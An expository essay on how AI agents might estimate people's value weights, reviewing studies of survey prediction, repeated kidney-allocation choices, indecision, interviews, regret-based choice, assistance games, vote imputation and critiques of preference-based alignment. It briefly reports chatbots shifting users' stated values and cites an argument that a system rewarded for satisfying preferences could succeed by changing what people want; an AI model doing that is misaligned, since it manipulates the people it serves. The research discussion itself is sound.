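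Predicting a person's answers to new questions is harder than filling in their missing answers to old ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model that Kim and Lee trained on decades of American survey data. It filled gaps in people's answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been on the survey. An agent will often face new questions. For example, a household that wants advice on its first heat pump hasn't answered any questions about heat pumps before.

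### Questions that put one value above another

None of these survey tests produces value weights. A model can predict that someone will call the environment important without estimating how much income that person would give up to protect it. Many of the questions are about things other than values, such as how happy people are or how much corruption they see.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the postmaterialist questions come closest to measuring priorities. People answer them by picking the most important aims for their country from a short list that includes economic growth and giving people more say in decisions.

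| Topic | GPT-4o, no statements | GPT-4o, 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Postmaterialist questions | 34.7% | 30.0% |

The large gain on religion is unsurprising, since someone who says they pray every day will probably also say that they believe in God. The statements made no difference to predictions on economic questions, many of which set one aim against another, such as equality against incentives to work. They made predictions slightly worse on the postmaterialist questions, where random guessing would have scored 25%.

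In the later study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the postmaterialist questions again had the lowest accuracy of the 13 topics, at 37.5% with lists of statements and 42.2% with written profiles. This may be partly because people's own answers change. If someone would choose economic growth one month and more say in decisions the next, even complete information about their other opinions would not make their answer predictable.

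## Repeated choices and interviews: whether people have fixed weights

Every method described so far assumes that a person has weights to find. If the weights change from day to day, or if people don't decide by weighing at all, a better estimator won't help. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people the same question many times and by interviewing them about how they decide.

### The same patients, again and again

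In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

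The first study recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who gave at least 300 answers. The second recruited 82 and analysed 52. In the second study the six pairs appeared twice per session, so a participant could see the same pair 20 times.

Three of the pairs in the second study were easy. Over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people repeated their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one of them, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Answers split 53% to 47%, and people made their own usual choice 86% of the time on average. For the other two hard pairs, that average was 86% and 88%.

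These percentages can't fall below 50%, because a person's usual choice is whichever one they made more often. Someone who chose by coin toss all 20 times would score about 59% on average, so 86% is roughly two thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect consistency. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the hard pairs, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the pair above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Misclicks don't explain the changes either, since a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients also doesn't explain them, because one easy pair differed on all five features, just like the hard ones.

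The best predictor of a changed answer was the difference between the scores that a person's fitted weights gave the two patients. People changed their answers more often when the scores were similar. This finding is slightly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers. The larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted the weights only to the other pairs and still found the link. The 404 people it analysed, who had all completed at least three sessions, changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

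Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and used it to predict the choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs. The table shows how often two models predicted the same choice in the second study.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, two sessions | 80% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 73% |
| Imaginary person who always follows one rule, two sessions | 89% |

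People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the gap would probably have been larger if both comparisons had used models fitted to the same amount of data. The comparison between strangers used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which are less noisy than models fitted to 60 answers.

The last row shows how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 89% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but the imaginary person never makes a mistake, and a real person with fixed weights who sometimes errs on close calls would also fall short of 89%.

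### What a changed answer can mean

The logistic choice model predicts that someone with fixed weights will change their answer often on close calls and rarely on easy ones. The observed changes fit this pattern, so they are not in themselves evidence against fixed weights.

Suppose a participant sees a pair 20 times and picks patient A 14 times. The stability score is 70%, whatever the order of the answers. The order could help to explain them:

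| Explanation | Likely pattern in the 20 answers |
|---|---|
| Random error around fixed weights | The six choices of B are scattered |
| Learning what one thinks | B appears mostly in early sessions, then A every time |
| Changed values | A every time up to some point, then B every time |
| Indecision | The six choices of B are scattered |

Researchers can therefore use repeated choices to distinguish a lasting shift from scattered changes, but not error from indecision or learning from changed values. Learning and changed values differ in whether the early answers expressed a real priority or a first attempt at forming one, which the choices don't show.

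The follow-up found signs of a lasting shift in some people. Models fitted to separate sessions from the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Random error alone would make sessions a day apart differ as much as sessions two weeks apart, so something else was also changing slightly.

The people with the most stable answers came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and started skipping the rest of the information. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but that choices alone can't show which case it is.

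Personal models made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 unstable participants, who were below the median on two measures of stability, than for the 147 who were above it on both. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict random choices. But in three of four tests, the models also got worse for the unstable group as more questions passed since training, as one would expect if the participants' weights were changing. The kidney simulations described earlier showed that such changes can also cancel the advantage of choosing questions carefully.

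### People who would rather not choose

Boerstler's participants had to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about kidney allocation. One group of 62 people could flip a coin instead of picking a patient, while the other group of 60 had to pick.

The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. If these people had been evenly torn, forcing them to choose would have split those answers equally, and the more popular patient in each pair would have received 77% of the votes overall. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient received 83%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who chose the coin had a leaning but preferred not to act on it, and would have given about 71% of those answers to the more popular patient if forced to choose.

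One of their examples shows how this can mislead an estimator. Two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose between them, an overwhelming majority pick the lighter drinker, but when people are allowed to flip a coin instead, most do. A logistic model fitted only to the forced choices would give a large weight to a single weekly drink.

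In a second study, 132 people answered 40 questions in which they could choose between two patients or flip a coin, and 106 of them flipped at least once. McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for the flips by fitting each to half of a person's answers and predicting the other half. The explanation that people flip when the patients are too similar predicted best for 29 people, and the explanation that they flip when both patients have a strong claim predicted best for another 22. A neural network, which gives no explanation, predicted best for 30. With only 20 answers to fit, the best explanation for any one person is uncertain, but it seems unlikely that everyone hesitates for the same reason.

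Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, reuse these data to compare people with language models. They argue that hesitation can signal unresolved moral conflict or a need for more thought, and that treating it as noise loses this information. The 2024 and 2025 models they tested almost never chose to flip a coin.

Training four smaller models on the human answers made them choose the coin flip more often, but mostly on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their coin flips came on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. To find out whether someone is undecided, an agent would do better to offer a coin flip as an option than to predict when the person would choose it.

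### How people say they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of choice. Each person said which features of a patient should count, then talked through three pairs of patients, two of which came from Boerstler's hard cases.

Many participants said that weighting features came closest to what they did, which somewhat supports the additive model. They could say which features weighed more, but couldn't give exact weights. When they explained particular choices, they also mentioned several things that fixed feature weights can't easily represent.

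Half of them used thresholds or otherwise counted a feature unevenly. One participant thought losing a parent was so terrible that it made no difference whether one child or two would suffer it. A fixed weight on the number of dependents can't represent this, because it makes the step from one to two worth as much as from none to one. An analyst could fix the problem by recording only whether a patient has dependents, but would have to know that this participant thinks that way and others don't.

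For some people, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough to have young children. To capture this, the analyst would have to add a feature that combines the two.

Other apparent shifts in weight may not be real. One participant reported giving more weight to waiting time in the third pair than in the second because the patients were closer on everything else. But even a feature with a fixed weight is more likely to decide a choice when the other features are close or cancel out. The participant may have noticed that waiting time decided the third pair and described that as a change in its weight.

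Ignoring small differences causes a deeper problem. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

A person might choose B over A and C over B because the patients in each pair are close and dependents decide, then choose A over C because those two are six years apart. No set of weights can reproduce these choices, because B would need a higher score than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C. Recoding the features doesn't help, because the problem comes from giving each patient a single score. With three pairs per interview, we couldn't tell whether anyone chooses in a circle like this.

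Four participants changed their minds while they talked. One had said that working hours were irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of a patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were unsure of some judgements, and several wanted more information about the patients. Someone who lacks information may assume one thing today and another tomorrow, so their answer can change while their values stay the same. A model with fixed weights would treat both changes of mind and changes of assumption as random error.

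### Matching the choice or matching the reasons

A simple model can leave out all of this and still predict well. McElfresh and colleagues required one group of 132 people to choose on all 40 questions. A model that scored patients by a weighted sum, with an allowance for hidden indecision, assigned a typical probability of about 63% to the choices people made. A neural network, which can represent thresholds and combinations, assigned about 61%. The network was the best model for 61 of the 132 people but did poorly for many others, probably because 20 answers per person were too few to train it. A simple model with few unknowns may therefore be safer when data are scarce.

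People don't always repeat their answers, as the survey tests also showed, so even an agent that knew everyone's usual choice would be wrong 12% to 14% of the time on the hard pairs.

Keswani and colleagues reply that a system can reach the same verdicts as a person for different reasons, and that people may not trust such a system. In their interviews, some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after the new kidney. Others did so because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups could give drinking the same weight and make the same choices. If they learned that the patient had stopped drinking years ago, the first group would have little reason to object, while the second might object as much as before.

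So the reasons matter most when the agent meets a case unlike those it learned from. But interviews give only indirect evidence of those reasons. People may invent reasons after choosing, as critics of the Dutch survey pointed out, and some of these participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

If people partly work out their priorities while discussing them, the discussion may affect the priorities they arrive at. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults. Each person read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each one, they wrote advice and completed a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

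The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The main measure was how much a person favoured personal values, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as security and concern for others. Before the second round, all four groups slightly favoured social values on average. Afterwards, all three chatbot groups favoured personal values on average. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. This is small to medium by the usual standards for effect sizes, and about as large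 as researchers usually get when they try to change people's values.

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement, power and similar values. People's ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

The difference was indistinguishable from zero by the third round, which involved no AI and took about six minutes. The remaining gaps ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points. The chatbot groups had moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The control group had drifted 0.11 points towards personal values, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

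The experiment can't show what caused the shift, because the chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the control group. The extra thinking may have mattered more than anything the chatbots wrote. This distinction hardly matters for an agent that learns about people by talking to them, since its conversations also take time and thought. Participants also considered strangers' dilemmas, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people discuss their own.

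An agent that asked about values at the end of such a chat would have concluded that the average participant put personal values first, but ten minutes earlier it would have concluded the opposite. People's opinions of the chatbots didn't predict how much their answers shifted, so the agent couldn't have corrected for the shift by asking whether they found the chatbot helpful. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. This is difficult in the hybrid setting, where the agent measures values through the conversation itself, but it could repeat a few questions on another day.

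### Stable over years, variable within a day

Schwartz and other psychologists regard value priorities as fairly stable in adults. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three things that Schwartz thinks can change these priorities, none of which is a ten-minute conversation: events that affect a whole society, such as war; physical decline with age; and personal events, such as becoming a parent.

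Only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, most of them for three years or less, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. One of the longer ones, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed a German panel from about age 21 in 1990 to their mid to late forties. For three of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the correlation between one wave and the next ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 and generally rose with age. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who cares more than most people about tradition in one wave has roughly a two-in-three chance of doing so in the next.

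This is compatible with a shift after a conversation, partly because a correlation measures only where people stand relative to each other. If a conversation moved everyone 0.4 points in the same direction, the correlation between their scores before and after would still be perfect.

A person's weights can also fluctuate from day to day around a steady average. Suppose long-run weights on efficiency have a standard deviation of 0.1 across drivers, and each driver's daily weight varies around their own long-run weight with the same standard deviation. Two single-day readings taken years apart would then have a correlation of only 0.5, even if nobody's long-run weight had changed. Averaging ten days' readings each time would raise the correlation to 0.91. The German figures could therefore reflect real change over the years, stable priorities that a single questionnaire measures badly, or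 both.

The weights an agent should estimate depend on the decision. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that a person's choice is best predicted by the values active when they make it. For tonight's film, today's weights may be the right ones. For a heat pump that will last fifteen years, the long-run average seems a better guide, and the agent would need readings from several days to estimate it.

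*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that values a person considers highly important are much more stable than those the person considers less important. An agent could therefore probably rely on its estimate of someone's top value for longer than on its estimate of the order of the values below it.

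## What follows when an AI acts on an estimate

A single trip showed that a driver who never errs has an efficiency weight w between 0 and 8/11. Every weight in that range predicts that the driver will make the same choice between those routes tomorrow, so the agent can predict that choice without knowing w more precisely. But the range can be too wide when the agent has to choose something new on the driver's behalf.

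### Three travel plans

Suppose the agent has to sign the driver up for one of three year-long travel plans. Plan X scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, so it is worth w. Plan Y has the opposite scores and is worth 1 − w. Plan Z scores 0.6 on both, so it is worth 0.6 whatever w is.

| Plan | Worth if w = 0 | Worth if w = 4/11 | Worth if w = 8/11 | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
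| X | 0 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An agent that acts on the midpoint of the range, 4/11, picks Y. If the true weight is 8/11, Y is worth 0.27 to the driver, when X would have been worth 0.73, a regret of 0.45. A cautious agent, one that minimizes the largest possible regret, picks Z, because Z is never more than 0.40 worse than the best plan.

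The case for caution is not overwhelming here. If every w in the range is equally likely, Z is worth 0.036 less than Y on average and lowers the largest regret by only 0.05. But the agent could instead assume that every ratio of the two weights, from 0 to 2⅔, is equally likely. The average w would then be 0.51, and Z would also be the best plan on average. Nothing in the driver's behaviour favours either assumption.

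The agent might also ask the driver about the weights before choosing. Y is best when w is below 0.4, Z when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and X when it is higher. If every w is equally likely, learning w exactly would raise the average worth of the chosen plan from 0.636 to 0.721. Asking can therefore improve this decision by at most about 0.085 on average, and if it would bother the driver more than that, the agent should choose without asking.

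One question provides most of that gain. Asking whether the driver prefers X to Y shows whether w is above 0.5, and knowing that is worth 0.071. A question that showed only whether w is above 0.05 would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose Y after either answer, yet its information gain is 0.36 bits. An agent that picks questions by information gain can therefore waste them if it has only one decision to make.

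### Choosing when many rewards fit

Skalse and colleagues give a yes-or-no test of whether data are good enough for a particular use: every reward that fits the data must lead to the same result. The driver's trip passes this test for repeating the trip and fails it for choosing a travel plan. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how badly data fail. They describe each use by a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the person's true reward. They then choose the x that minimises

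max L(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the data

They call the remaining loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use. For the travel plans, the loss is regret, the best choice is Z, and the uninformativeness is 0.40. If that is too much to risk, the agent needs more data.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m among all the rewards that fit, and returns (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. For the driver, the difference between X and Y is 2w − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 0.45. Rob-ReL therefore returns −0.27, the value at the midpoint weight of 4/11. This is the safest estimate of how much the driver prefers X to Y, but acting on it leads to Y, which isn't the safest plan.

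Lazzati and Metelli prove that with enough recorded behaviour, Rob-ReL's error is very probably at most a small amount ε above the lowest achievable worst-case error. The worst-case error it reports is also within ε of the correct figure. The data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and halving ε takes about four times as many recorded trajectories. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

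The feedback also has to be accurate. The method allows for demonstrations that fall short of the best behaviour by a known amount, but it assumes every comparison is correct. One careless answer could therefore rule out the person's real reward, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

One example of Rob-ReL uses a simulated person, Alice, on a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program received six pieces of feedback and had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The rewards that fitted her feedback allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the same set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't show which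 policy Alice preferred. This is one small example, and the program knew the policies and the road exactly, so it doesn't test the guarantee for limited data.

Lazzati and Metelli also argue, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), that worst-case reasoning can be too conservative. They propose acting on the average of the rewards that fit the observed behavior. As with the driver, the difficulty is deciding what to average over. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more probable than others before any data arrive, so they construct a starting belief that makes every policy equally probable. This removes the bias, but real people don't adopt every possible policy equally often, so an agent that knows something about people should probably use that knowledge.

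### Assistance games

An agent can gather more data about a person's weights if the person is there to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the weights θ that define it. The robot starts with a belief about θ and revises it as it watches the person act. It learns what the person wants without coming to want the same things for itself. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to help with the coffee.

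In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples, with no other information, should treat every θ from 0 to 1/3 as equally likely. It should act on the average, 1/6, and make 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, acting on the average weights gives the best result on average. This is the midpoint rule again, not the cautious one.

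The game also gives the person a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

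Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of weights. Robots had less regret when they learned from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations designed to collect the most reward. They did best when they assumed a moderate amount of error in the demonstrations. A robot that models the behaviour as random learns nothing from it, and one that models it as perfect can't distinguish between the many different weights that predict the same path.

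### When the agent misreads the person

These benefits depend on the robot knowing how the person chooses. If the person with θ = 0.49 makes two staples without thinking about the robot, a robot that expects teaching will make 90 more, and the person loses the 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against assuming that the person isn't teaching, because experienced users have good reason to depart from the behaviour that standard learning methods assume.

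A person's false beliefs can do more damage. The driver in the earlier example wrongly thinks that the city route saves fuel. An agent that assumes the driver knows the facts concludes that w is above 8/11. Plan X is best for every weight in that range, so the agent signs the driver up for X and calculates that asking first would be worth nothing. If this driver cares only about fuel, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. Minimising the largest possible regret doesn't help, because the agent has already ruled out the true weight.

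An agent therefore has to be uncertain about its model of the person as well as the weights, or it may see no reason to ask when asking matters most. It can't allow for every conceivable planner, since its regret could then always be at least half the maximum, but allowing for a few plausible mistakes helps. Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance that the person holds the false belief about fuel, in which case any w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Learning w is then worth about 0.026 instead of nothing, which could easily justify one question before a year-long commitment.

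The game also assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it. People who are still working out their priorities can't reliably teach them to the AI, and even a short conversation can shift their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only on satisfying expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want. The game can't represent this problem because it holds θ fixed.

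### Votes that nobody cast

When software estimates many people's views, errors about individuals can also add up to a false picture of the group. Platforms such as Polis and Remesh let thousands of people submit proposals and vote on one another's. Nobody can read them all, so software predicts the missing votes, and organisers use the results to look for consensus and opposing camps. A council that combined estimates of people's value weights, rather than their votes, would face the same risk.

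Suppose ten residents split evenly over a wind farm. One model misclassifies two supporters as opponents. Another misclassifies one supporter and one opponent. Both models get eight residents right, but the first estimates support at 30% and the second at the correct 50%.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, looked for such differences in 14 consultations. The smallest consultation, on Seattle's minimum wage, had 2,995 votes. In the largest, on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals in 22 languages. That is about 16 votes per person, or 0.4% of all possible votes, so software would have to fill in the other 99.6%.

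The researchers trained models on 70% of the votes in each consultation, used 15% to choose settings, and tested predictions on the remaining 15%. The models included neural networks and simpler methods that copied the votes of people with similar voting records. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of supporting votes and the share of opposing votes that a model predicted correctly. They then compared accuracy with three measures of how well the completed votes preserved the group's opinions. R² is the share of the variation in each measure that accuracy accounts for.

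| What the measure checks | R² with accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals whose approval rate stays within the margin of error of the observed votes | 0.05 | No model above 95% in any consultation |
| Largest error in any group's approval of a proposal, averaged over proposals | 0.13 (political groups) | 21.7 points |
| Whether the same camps of like-minded voters appear after prediction (0 = chance, 100 = identical) | 0.14 | 22.9 |

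The most accurate model overall, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, ranked only fifth or sixth on these measures. Models that combined the text of the proposals with a learned profile of each voter were slightly less accurate but distorted opinion much less. Giving the models more votes per person improved accuracy and the approval rates of groups but hardly changed the other two measures.

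The finding that the scores are only weakly linked to accuracy is more convincing than the low scores themselves. Two of the three consultations behind the 21.7 points had only about six votes per proposal, so some of the apparent distortion may be chance variation in the votes held back for testing. The margin of error assumes that the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. If they differ, a correct prediction can fall outside the margin. Camps found in an almost empty table may also be unreliable, which would lower the third score even for a perfect model.

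Lequeu and colleagues say that predicted votes can't replace real participation. A council could at least publish observed and predicted approval separately, and collect more votes on any proposal where the predictions would change its decision.

### Are preferences the right target?

So far the agent has aimed to give people what they prefer, and the difficulty has been finding out what that is. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this aim for general-purpose assistants. They think the additive model behind value weights has many strengths but leaves out too much.

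The first objection is that people can't always trade one value against another. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. Under any fixed weights, one option would still rank higher or the two would tie. Weights also don't record why a person accepts a trade-off.

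A range of weights can also represent the emigrant's case, but it means something different there. The driver has a weight that the agent doesn't know but can learn by asking. The emigrant may have no such weight, and repeated questions may only push them to invent one.

The second objection is that people's preferences change. If they change because people learn new facts, an agent can aim at what those people would want if they were better informed. But preferences also drift, or change because people decide to live differently or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences alone can't determine which the agent should serve. A third objection is that some preferences, such as an angry person's wish to hurt someone, shouldn't be satisfied at all.

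Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The driver's choice of route is one such task. They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant admits what it doesn't know about a person, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. It still has to learn each person's preferences, so it would need estimates like the ones described here.

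One reply is that a richer utility function could include context, promises, social norms and concern for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the added detail would make the weights harder to identify, because a utility function with no restrictions can fit any behaviour, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends preference-based training by comparing it to theories of justice that try to reduce obvious wrongs without first describing a perfect society. The version published in *Philosophy & Technology* argues that local comparisons and constant revision are strengths when people disagree and circumstances are complex. This is a good defence of repeatedly collecting feedback on a chatbot and correcting it. It applies less well to an agent that buys a heat pump for a household, because if the agent chooses the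 wrong one, the household will already own it when the mistake is discovered.

An assistant can't apply a proposed standard such as "respect the person's values" until it knows what those values are. Most existing norms are meant for human assistants, who bring a lifetime of background understanding to them. Negotiation may end without agreement, or may produce standards that suit a majority at a minority's expense. The proposal probably replaces part of the problem of estimating what one person wants with the problem of estimating what a group would accept.

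### Describing a person and deciding what to do

Some of this dispute comes from confusing the question of what a person prefers with the question of what an AI system should do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. This makes it easy to assume that an accurate description of someone's preferences settles what an AI system should do.

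An estimate of the driver's weights doesn't settle which travel plan the agent should choose. With the same information about the driver, the agent picks Y if it wants the best average result and Z if it wants to limit the largest regret, and it may do better to ask first. More data about the weights could make the choice easier, but they can't show how much risk the agent should take on the driver's behalf.

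Other people's interests may also matter. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. They may be right about that, but whether the chatbot should write the stories also depends on the copyright holders' interests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

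Even when only one person is affected, it matters why the agent consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements shape a chatbot. They may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide. The last two also apply to someone's value weights. Suppose the agent knows that a driver's w is 0.7, but has good reason to think this driver would be happier with Y, the greener plan. If the weights are only evidence about what would be good for the driver, the agent could weigh them against its other evidence and choose Y. If the driver has the authority to decide, the agent can explain its concern, but it should sign the driver up for X.
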